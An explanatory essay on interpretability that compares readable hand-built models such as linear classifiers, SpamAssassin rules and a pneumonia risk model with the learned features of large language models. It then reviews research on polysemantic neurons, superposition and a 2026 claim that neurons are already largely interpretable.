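# Whether the interpretability lost in deep learning can be recovered for large language models

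## What was lost when learned features replaced hand-built ones?

Interpretability is the study of what a machine-learning model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. It has become more urgent largely because the way people build models has changed. A model turns an input, such as an email, into an output, such as the label "spam", by relying on properties of the input called features. Until roughly the early 2010s, people who worked on language mostly chose those features themselves and wrote the code that computed them. This work, called feature engineering, was slow, but it produced models whose parts had names.

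Neural networks learn their features from data instead. The largest ones that handle text are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They hold billions of learned numbers that no person wrote or labelled. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

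### A classifier with six named features

*Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) lists sparse linear models, generalized additive models and decision trees as the standard examples of models that people can read directly. A linear model is the simplest, and a small one fits on a page. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives one that judges whether a film review is positive or negative. Its sample review calls a film hokey and the writing second-rate, but says the cast is great and the music made the reviewer want to dance.

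The classifier's designer chooses six things to count or check. Training on labelled reviews then gives each feature a weight, a number that sets how strongly the feature pushes towards "positive" (above zero) or "negative" (below zero). The weights here are illustrative ones from the textbook. Each feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight.

| Feature | Value in this review | Weight | Contribution |
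|---|---|---|---|
| Words found on a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | +7.50 |
| Words found on a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.00 |
| Contains "no" (1 if yes, 0 if not) | 1 | −1.2 | −1.20 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | +1.50 |
| Contains "!" (1 if yes, 0 if not) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| Natural logarithm of the length (66 words and punctuation marks) | 4.19 | 0.7 | +2.93 |
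| Bias (a constant added to every review) | | | +0.10 |
| **Score** | | | **+0.83** |

The score is z = w·x + b, where x is the list of feature values, w the list of weights and b the bias. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any score to a number between 0 and 1 so that it can serve as a probability. A score of 0.83 becomes 0.70, which is above 0.5, so the classifier labels the review positive.

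Unlike the label alone, the table also shows that the classifier gets this review right partly because the review is 66 tokens long, which is an odd reason. Without the length feature, the score would be −2.10 and the label would be "negative".

Now suppose the designer decides that pronouns should have no say in the matter. The repair is to change the weight 0.5 to 0. The score drops by exactly 1.50, to −0.67, the probability of "positive" falls to 0.34, and the label flips. For this review that is a price, because the review is a favourable one, but the designer can work out the price beforehand. For any other review the score falls by half the number of such pronouns, and a review that has none keeps precisely the score it had. (The other five weights came out of training with the pronoun feature present, so a careful designer would retrain them afterwards.)

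Working spam filters used the same arithmetic, and one of them, the open-source SpamAssassin, once needed the same repair. It runs a long list of named tests on each email and adds up their scores. The manual that Ubuntu distributes for version 4.0.2 gives 5 points as the default threshold for spam. On New Year's Day 2010, Apache SpamAssassin's *Y2K10 Rule Bug* (2010) warned administrators that one test, FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, would fire on most mail dated 2010 or later, adding as many as 3.6 points to ordinary messages. They could download corrected rules, or they could add one line to a settings file that set the test's score to 0 and left every other test unchanged. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf*, a test with a score of 0 does not run.

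Such systems could still go wrong even though their tests had names. Uhlar (2008) reported in a bug report, *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, that two tests for future dates overlapped, so a single suspicious date could add as much as 7.3 points to a message's score. But Uhlar could show the problem by copying out two lines of scores and adding them. It is harder to judge how transparent larger hand-built systems were than these small cases suggest.

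### How learned features took over

Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) reported in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* that the vast majority of the best systems at the time applied linear statistical models to features researchers had designed for a single task. Many of these features came from the output of other programs, so the systems were pipelines. The winner of a 2003 competition to find names in news text used the words, their parts of speech, their prefixes and suffixes, a large list of known names, and the outputs of two other name-finding programs. Semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence, required parse trees (diagrams of a sentence's grammar) and many features computed from them. Collobert and colleagues observed that the best systems used more engineered features for harder tasks, and inferred that still harder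 tasks would need even more.

Their alternative was a neural network that received only the words and their capitalisation. A lookup table gave each of 100,000 words a vector of 50 numbers, now called an embedding. These numbers started as random values, and training adjusted them along with the rest of the network.

The network lagged behind the engineered systems when it learned only from each task's labelled examples. The researchers then trained a separate network on about 852 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reuters to score real eleven-word sequences higher than the same sequences with the middle word replaced. They copied the resulting embeddings into the task networks and trained those networks again. Finally, they gave in to what they called "the temptation" and added one hand-built feature per task, such as word endings or a list of known names.

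| Task | Engineered system | Network, labelled data only | With embeddings from unlabelled text | With one hand-made feature restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.24 | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.29 |
| Chunking (finding phrases) | 94.29 | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.32 |
| Finding names | 89.31 | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.59 |
| Semantic role labelling | 77.92 | 70.99 | 74.15 | 74.72 |

The first row gives the percentage of words tagged correctly. The other rows give F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed items and false alarms. The networks narrowly beat the engineered systems on three of the four tasks, but only after some feature engineering was reintroduced. On the fourth, semantic role labelling, they scored about three points lower than a system that used six parse trees per sentence.

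In 2011, the appeal of learned features lay more in the labour they saved and the generality of the method than in accuracy. Jurafsky and Martin say that recent systems avoid hand-designed features because of the human effort involved, and Collobert and colleagues had used much the same network for all four tasks. There was also a promising trend in their results, as embeddings learned from the larger body of unlabelled text did better on three of the four tasks than those learned from the smaller one. Unlabelled text is plentiful, and adding more of it is easier than adding more hours of linguists' work. Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, traces the later development from the word vectors of 2013, through embeddings that vary with a word's context, to the transformer, the 2017 network design that the GPT models use.

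In the word embeddings of the network trained only on labelled data, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "persuade" and "Blackstock". After training on the unlabelled text, they were "Austria", "Belgium", "Germany" and "Italy", and those of "reddish" were "greenish", "bluish" and "pinkish". The network had learned something about countries and colours, though no label in the data marked either. But nobody had assigned a meaning to any of the fifty numbers in a word's vector, and a reader could learn nothing about countries by looking at one of them.

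### Inside a large language model

An LLM takes this recipe much further. It first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. In a large model that vector has thousands of entries. From then on the model carries one vector at each token position, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result to it. Barez and colleagues write the step for a single layer, leaving out some rescaling, as two additions:

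h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the content of the stream at the start of the layer. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original embeddings plus everything the layers so far have added.

Attention moves information between positions through several heads working in parallel. Each head uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It measures how well the query at one position matches the keys at the positions available to it, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Another learned matrix transforms the result, which is then added to the stream. This is how information about "not" can reach the position of "good" in the phrase "not very good".

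The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Its units are called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in the stream by a weight, adds up the products and a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which is also the general term for any internal number the network computes while processing an input. A second matrix turns all the neurons' activations into an update to the stream.

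A neuron computes w·x + b and applies a nonlinear function to the result, as the sentiment classifier did in the film-review example. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of such classifiers stacked on top of one another. The network keeps all the arithmetic in the table but loses the table's first column.

Interpretability is lost at the first step, when the embedding table replaces a named token such as "great" with thousands of unnamed numbers. The problem grows in later layers, because each neuron takes unnamed numbers as inputs and passes more of them on through the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that the individual numbers in the residual stream have no good interpretation, however long one studies them. No operation there singles out individual coordinates, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring matrices to match, and get a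 model with the same outputs but entirely different numbers in its stream. Neurons are more promising, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the network stores more features than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis).

Training ordinarily gives a language model no credit for using features that a person could name. After its last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the final vector with a separate list of weights for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, predicting the next word is itself classification, with one class per word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, meaning all its learned weights and biases, to make the token that really came next more probable, and repeats this over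 an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions, which ordinarily gives it no credit for nameable features either.

Models also became much larger. The film-review classifier has seven learned numbers. In early 2024, Singh and colleagues described LLMs with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters and judged that size alone made it infeasible for a person to inspect their units. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 with downloadable weights in July 2025. It has about one trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for any given token.

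### Transparency and control

The film-review classifier gave its designer both transparency and control, which are easily confused. Transparency is the ability to say what the model uses to reach an output, and control is the ability to change one of those things without changing the rest. In a small linear model, both come from having named features with a single weight each.

Anyone with enough hardware can print every parameter and activation of an LLM with open weights, but those numbers come without a description that ties them to properties of the input. Many commercial models do not allow even this access, as Singh and colleagues note, because outsiders can reach them only through an interface that accepts and returns text. An LLM that has labelled a review "positive" will readily give a reason if asked, but nothing guarantees that the reason played any part in the computation. Singh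 and colleagues warn that such explanations are extremely prone to error, especially when the model produces them after the fact.

Control fails in a different way, because developers can change what an LLM does by many means but have much less assurance that they have changed nothing else. Suppose an operator wants an LLM to ignore pronouns when judging film reviews. No weight in the model stands for "pronouns in film reviews". The operator could set the embedding of "I" to zero, but that would damage every other task in which the word occurs, including requests that begin "I need". An instruction in the prompt takes little effort and may work, but it gives the operator no way to confirm that pronouns had no influence. Further training on suitable examples may also work, but it alters parameters on which other behaviours depend.

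Recovering either understanding or control of a model does not automatically bring the other. Barez and colleagues stress that even when researchers have found an internal mechanism and confirmed by experiment that it causes a behaviour, they may still be unable to control that behaviour reliably. Other parts of the network can compensate for a change, and an intervention that succeeds in one model or setting may fail in another. Researchers can also gain some control without full understanding. For example, they have found a direction in the residual stream, in effect a fixed list of numbers to add or subtract, that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has yet found.

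## How transparent were hand-built systems, and what would recovery mean?

A person can check the film-review classifier by hand, but many engineered systems in practical use were far larger. Whether those systems were transparent depends partly on what "transparent" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on a definition, and he questioned the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

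### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but they had no comparable guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. Researchers still use these distinctions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by them and limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can follow each tree.

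Simulatability depends on size at least as much as on the type of model. What counts as a reasonable time to work through a model is subjective, but Lipton points out that human ability is limited enough that people would disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. Someone who did one multiplication per second without stopping could work through a linear model with a million features in under twelve days. At that pace, the 32 billion parameters that Kimi K2 uses for a single token would take about a thousand years. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

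Transparency also depends on whether the person wants to follow one case or understand the whole model. A decision tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million endpoints. A person can follow one case through its 20 questions but can't take in the whole tree.

A linear model can also lose its decomposability through feature engineering. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as deep networks, which can use nearly raw data. For example, the name-finding system that won the 2003 competition took the outputs of two other name-finding programs as inputs. A weight on such an input shows how much the system relied on the other program, but not what that program based its output on.

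Even a weight on a plainly named feature can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. If vulnerable people get vaccinated more often, a model without those features can make the vaccine look harmful. *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) adds that these effects are harder to sort out when a model has thousands or millions of overlapping features, as many did.

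### The pneumonia model

The best case for the old transparency comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is the method behind the film-review classifier. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.)

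A less accurate system that produced readable if-then rules learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

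The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else might need correcting. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight, and they chose that model.

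Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a generalized additive model that allows for pairs of features:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that training fits to one feature, where a linear model would have a single weight, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. With 46 features and 10 pairs, the model can be shown in 56 graphs, few enough for an expert to look at every one. Being readable did not make the model less accurate on this task. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a much less readable method that combines many decision trees.

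The asthma graph again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk, but an expert could now delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Deleting the graph changes the score of every patient with asthma by one fixed amount and the score of every other patient by another. The average score over the training patients stays the same because each graph averages zero over those patients.

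Other graphs suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment was again the reason. Deleting the asthma graph would leave both patterns in place. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-based system of the 1990s had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed the problem then. In a keynote lecture, Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns the rules had missed. Reading one model thoroughly does not reveal what a more accurate model has learned from the same data.

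The researchers also could not have repaired the asthma pattern from the graph alone. They needed to know how hospitals treated asthmatics and what the model was for. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers and needs repair only before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. This model had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. An expert who spent a minute on each term's graph would need more than nine eight-hour days to look through them all. They instead examined the model's predictions for three patients and showed the six terms that contributed most to each patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top four were counts of hospital stays over different periods.

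They still call this larger model intelligible, which seems fair for single predictions, since they estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. But they concede that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a model this size. The researchers of the 1990s had rejected neural networks because nobody could search them for unknown dangers, and a readable model with thousands of terms begins to have the same problem.

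### What a label proves

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has a more basic objection, which applies to small models too. His example in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) is a diagram in which the season affects both rainfall and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but its mathematics would be the same if someone replaced every label with a random string, or used it to model how exercise and room temperature affect sleep.

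Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean establishing what its internal parts correspond to in the world. A programmer who names a variable "tree" has not shown that the variable tracks trees. Someone still has to check, and Wentworth thinks people are no better at checking the variable than at checking an unlabelled neuron. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because the missing labels make people's ignorance obvious.

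In the pneumonia data, the feature name "heart rate" is misleading. The value is zero for 91% of patients because the people who compiled the records entered zero whenever the rate was normal or unmeasured. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The name of SpamAssassin's test for future dates also became misleading in 2010.

However, both examples also count against treating hand-built and learned parts as equally obscure. A hand-built feature has a name and also a definition that people can look up. Caruana and colleagues noticed that the heart-rate graph had an odd shape, inspected the records and found the explanation. A SpamAssassin administrator could open the faulty test and read the pattern it matched. A neuron has no such definition, so researchers must use observation and experiment to work out what it responds to. As Wentworth says, a label proves nothing by itself,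 but it is much easier to check when a person wrote the code behind it.

The comparison depends on model size. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with his main point but thought the title too strong. A probabilistic model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly more interpretable than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion, neither would be interpretable in any useful sense. Another reader doubted that probabilistic models often need so many fewer parameters, and expected this only where people already understood a process well enough to constrain the model, or where the data were too noisy to support anything but a simple one.

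In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) argues that language models are hard to interpret because of their subject matter, and that their being made of matrices has little to do with it. People can write about anything that exists or could exist, so any system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would need representations of the whole world. 1a3orn expects that these would be hard to read in any format. 1a3orn is confident in this prediction but has no equally capable system of another kind to test it on. If it is correct, hand-built systems were readable partly because they did so much less.

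The premise that deep learning destroyed an earlier transparency is true of small hand-built models but only partly true of large ones. Large engineered systems had definitions that people could look up and parts that they could switch off, but nobody could understand a whole system at once. These systems are a fairer standard for a language model than a small model with only seven numbers.

### Five tests of recovery

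Most attempts to understand language models are post-hoc interpretability, meaning they explain a model after training rather than design it to be readable. Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but wrong, particularly when their makers optimise them to satisfy an audience. He asks researchers to state what an explanation is for and show that it serves that purpose. The cases above suggest five things to ask for.

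| Test | Small linear model | Large engineered system | A pass for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the parts | A person defined every feature | Definitions existed, but some led into other programs, and names could mislead | Descriptions of the parts behind a behaviour correctly predict when those parts are active and when they are not |
| Tracing the computation | A few products and a sum | Often possible for one case, with effort | A faithful step-by-step account of an output, which experiments on the steps confirm |
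| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Exact, by hand | Exact only by running the system, though people could foresee the effect of some parts | People who have the explanation forecast new outputs better than people who have only seen past outputs |
| Editing one thing at a time | Change one weight and calculate the effect beforehand | Change one score, but overlapping features may carry the same information | The chosen behaviour changes as intended, even on reworded inputs, and other behaviours stay as they were |
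| Coverage | The list of weights is the whole model | A complete list existed, but nobody could examine all of it carefully | Good grounds for saying that nothing relevant to the question is missing from the explanation |

Naming adapts Lipton's decomposability to meet Wentworth's objection by requiring a description to fit more than the examples that suggested it. A researcher who calls a neuron a tree detector should look for trees that fail to activate it and for other things that do.

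A language model is too large for anyone to calculate by hand, so simulatability splits into tracing and prediction. Tracing requires a shorter account that is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the model actually performs. Prediction tests whether the account helps someone forecast the model's output on the next input. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that no standard way to measure simulatability existed. It counted people's correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study had measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's real output. Tests on language models also need a baseline for comparison, because anyone can predict that a chatbot will name Paris as the capital of France, and a correct forecast of that answer is no evidence for a theory of the model's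 internals.

The asthma repair is the standard for editing. In an additive model, an expert can calculate in advance how an edit will affect every patient, but with a language model researchers have to measure side effects, and they can measure only the ones they think to look for. The lung-disease and chest-pain graphs show that even a clean edit may not be enough if other parts of the model encode a similar pattern.

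The pneumonia researchers lacked coverage when they turned down their most accurate models. Unlike the other tests, coverage can't be passed by accumulating successes, because a team could correctly identify a million parts of a language model and still miss the one that makes it behave dangerously. But a complete inventory may not be necessary. Ruling out one kind of hidden mechanism could be enough to decide whether a model is safe for a particular use, provided the method for finding such mechanisms has a known failure rate.

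Algorithmic transparency is not among the five, because proving that training settles on a single solution does not explain what that solution does. The logistic regression model in the pneumonia study came from a well-understood training method but still learned that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

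## Can individual neurons be read?

Neurons are the parts of a language model most like the features of older models. A neuron has one activation per token, so a researcher can print its activations above a text and look for a pattern. If most neurons followed patterns that people could describe, researchers could begin to name the parts of an LLM.

Researchers usually try to read a neuron by running a large collection of text or images through the model, picking out the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, and looking for what those examples have in common.

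### The cat-and-car neuron

Reading individual neurons worked well at first on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons that detected edges, curves, floppy ears and wheels. Many neurons that had looked mysterious turned out to have a simple explanation. But Olah and colleagues concluded that some neurons would not make sense however seriously someone investigated them.

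Their best-known counterexample, neuron 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. Such neurons are hard for engineers to use the way they used the old features. An engineer cannot tell from a high activation in 4e:55 whether the picture contains a cat or a car, and silencing the neuron to make the model ignore cats would also interfere with its recognition of cars.

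The team also found a car-detecting neuron that seemed to feed into a group of neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later layers could retrieve it.

### Asking GPT-4 to explain GPT-2

Language models have too many neurons for people to study one at a time. In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project that used one language model to explain the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL. This model from 2019 has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 neurons.

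For each neuron, GPT-4 received short passages of text with the neuron's activation on every token, and wrote a brief explanation, such as "words for boats". A second run of GPT-4, given the explanation but not the activations, then estimated the activation on each token. For "words for boats", the estimates should be high on "ferry" and "canoe" and close to zero elsewhere. The score measured how closely the estimates followed the real activations. A perfect match scored 1, and unrelated estimates scored about 0.

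This is a reasonable version of the naming test, and few explanations passed it. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a looser standard, by which 5,203 neurons (1.7% of the total) had explanations that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activations.

A neuron might have scored low because it had no simple pattern, because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because GPT-4 described the pattern correctly but then made poor estimates from its own description. Explanations by human contractors also scored badly, which suggested that the neurons were at least part of the problem. Anthropic researchers reached a similar view in the same year, using a human rater to score neurons in a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0 because the rater could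 not form any hypothesis about it.

### Superposition in two dimensions

By then researchers had a theory of why neurons were hard to read. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, describes small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. The networks kept only the most important features when many were active at once, but when each feature was rarely active, they kept more features than they had dimensions, which caused some interference between them.

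For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions by giving each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. The network stores the active features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature by measuring how far the total points along that feature's arrow (the dot product of the two). The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each active feature adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 0.5 from each of the others.

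| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network replaces negative readings with zero, it recovers the first row perfectly. In the second row, it recovers the right two features but at half their strength. In the third row, the arrows cancel, so it recovers nothing.

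Sharing two dimensions among three features works well if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each one is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active on about 3 inputs in 10,000. A network that gave each dimension to a single feature and discarded the third would miss the third feature on 100 inputs in 10,000. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active on half of all inputs, and sharing would work badly. Most things people write about are rare in this sense. For example, very few sentences mention Colorado or pneumonia.

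Packing concepts more tightly into a network makes mistakes in reading them worse. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the theory, describes a two-neuron network with five concepts and warns that "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". This happens if the concepts are represented by five arrows 72 degrees apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". When "dog" and "heart" are both active, each has a reading of 0.19, while "apple", which is absent, has a reading of 0.62. Larger networks have more room, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains a huge number of directions nearly at right angles to each other.

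Suppose the page's vertical and horizontal axes each represent one neuron, and A's arrow points straight up. If we ignore the nonlinear function, the vertical neuron has the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, while the horizontal neuron has 0 for A, −0.87 for B and 0.87 for C. Both neurons are polysemantic, even though the network has a separate direction for every feature. If this theory is right, researchers should look for these directions instead of reading neurons one by one. This reasoning led many of them to sparse autoencoders.

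Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe in neurons, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, a network with two neurons might store only two features but represent each as a diagonal direction. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

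### The case that networks are already clean

Cammarata helped establish the evidence for superposition, but on 15 October 2026 he withdrew his support for it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that he and much of the field misread their standard examples.

He looked again at the images that activate 4e:55 for a single thing they might all show, and decided that it was a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, foxes' faces activate it but a dobermann's does not. These cases support the new description,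 because nobody would have predicted a pool table from "cats and cars". According to a 30 October revision of the essay, the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common, so "V shape" alone is probably not a full description either.

Cammarata also rejects the example of the car hidden among the dog neurons, because he finds that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out. He knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

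Cammarata's evidence from retraining is more important than either example. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After he added ordinary later improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, he judged 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for particular cars when the network had more room. If superposition were the rule, the smallest networks should have mixed the most unrelated things instead.

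This is good evidence about image classifiers, though it rests on Cammarata's own judgement of what is interpretable. A classifier may lose little accuracy by merging similar cars to save room, but a language model has to deal with almost anything that people write, so it may lose more accuracy if it saves room this way.

Cammarata has another explanation for untidy neurons in language models, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones, which lead to others in turn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected an arbitrary mixture of patterns.

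Poor tools can also make a neuron seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to do this, until he saw that in the unrelated cases it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had hidden this because it showed only the text before each token. Another neuron responded to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded, and translating the Bengali also led to "pr".

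### What the percentages count

The essay's most quoted figure is that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Neurons in models like Qwen3 have two lists of weights where older designs had one, and they multiply the results:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the neuron's input from the residual stream, and g and u are its two lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first part acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u·x. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed vector, w, and adds the result to the stream. A positive activation pushes the stream along w and a negative one pushes it the opposite way, so one neuron can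 have two different effects.

Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary. It classifies roughly another 7% of the poles as having two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2–4% of them. Hindustan Times reports that he also re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

| Audit | What it examined | What counted | Result |
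|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | An explanation from GPT-4 that accounts for over half the variation in activations | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles of Qwen3-32B | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed | About 90% |

The figures in the last column rise from 1.7% to 90%, but the model, the unit and the standard for success all changed between the first row and the last. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, praises the work but points out that the comparison is not like for like. The two GPT-2 XL rows concern the same network, but a neuron can have one main meaning without a one-line explanation that predicts half of the variation in its activations. The random choice of 500 neurons could move the 70% by only about four points either way, so the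 definition of "one main meaning" matters much more than the sample.

The switch to poles also matters because a neuron in Qwen3-32B could have two poles that each count as clean and still have two functions. Activations in GPT-2 XL barely go below zero, so each of its neurons effectively has one pole.

### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". An OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, while Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, reportedly thought it was fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer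 on the dangers of AI, responded with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions.

Cammarata concedes part of Nanda's objection. He writes that the proportion of neurons that represent one thing depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what people count as one thing. His Titanic neuron responds strongly to the ship and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He does not think the exact proportion matters much, and cares more about why two things share a neuron. If they share it because the network treats them as similar, he thinks researchers can study the network directly without first untangling it.

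The two men are partly answering different questions. The story of "iy" and "do it yourself" is a good reason to doubt that the network combined the two at random. It is less useful to someone who sees a high activation and wants to know which of the two is in the text. A determined investigator could also find a link between almost any two things, especially after seeing the examples. The best protection is to test whether a description predicts activations on text the investigator has not seen.

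Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on its neurons and wrote descriptions, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three main ways:

- A judge model used a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had estimated from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo.
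- A model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "American places" would do well for a neuron that responds to Colorado. A test that required telling Colorado from Utah would be harder. The second result is better evidence, because the estimates had to be good enough for the rest of the model to use.

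In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues also define a neuron's job more strictly. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then group the cases into what they call modes. They found that most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but they state that some neurons are still polysemantic.

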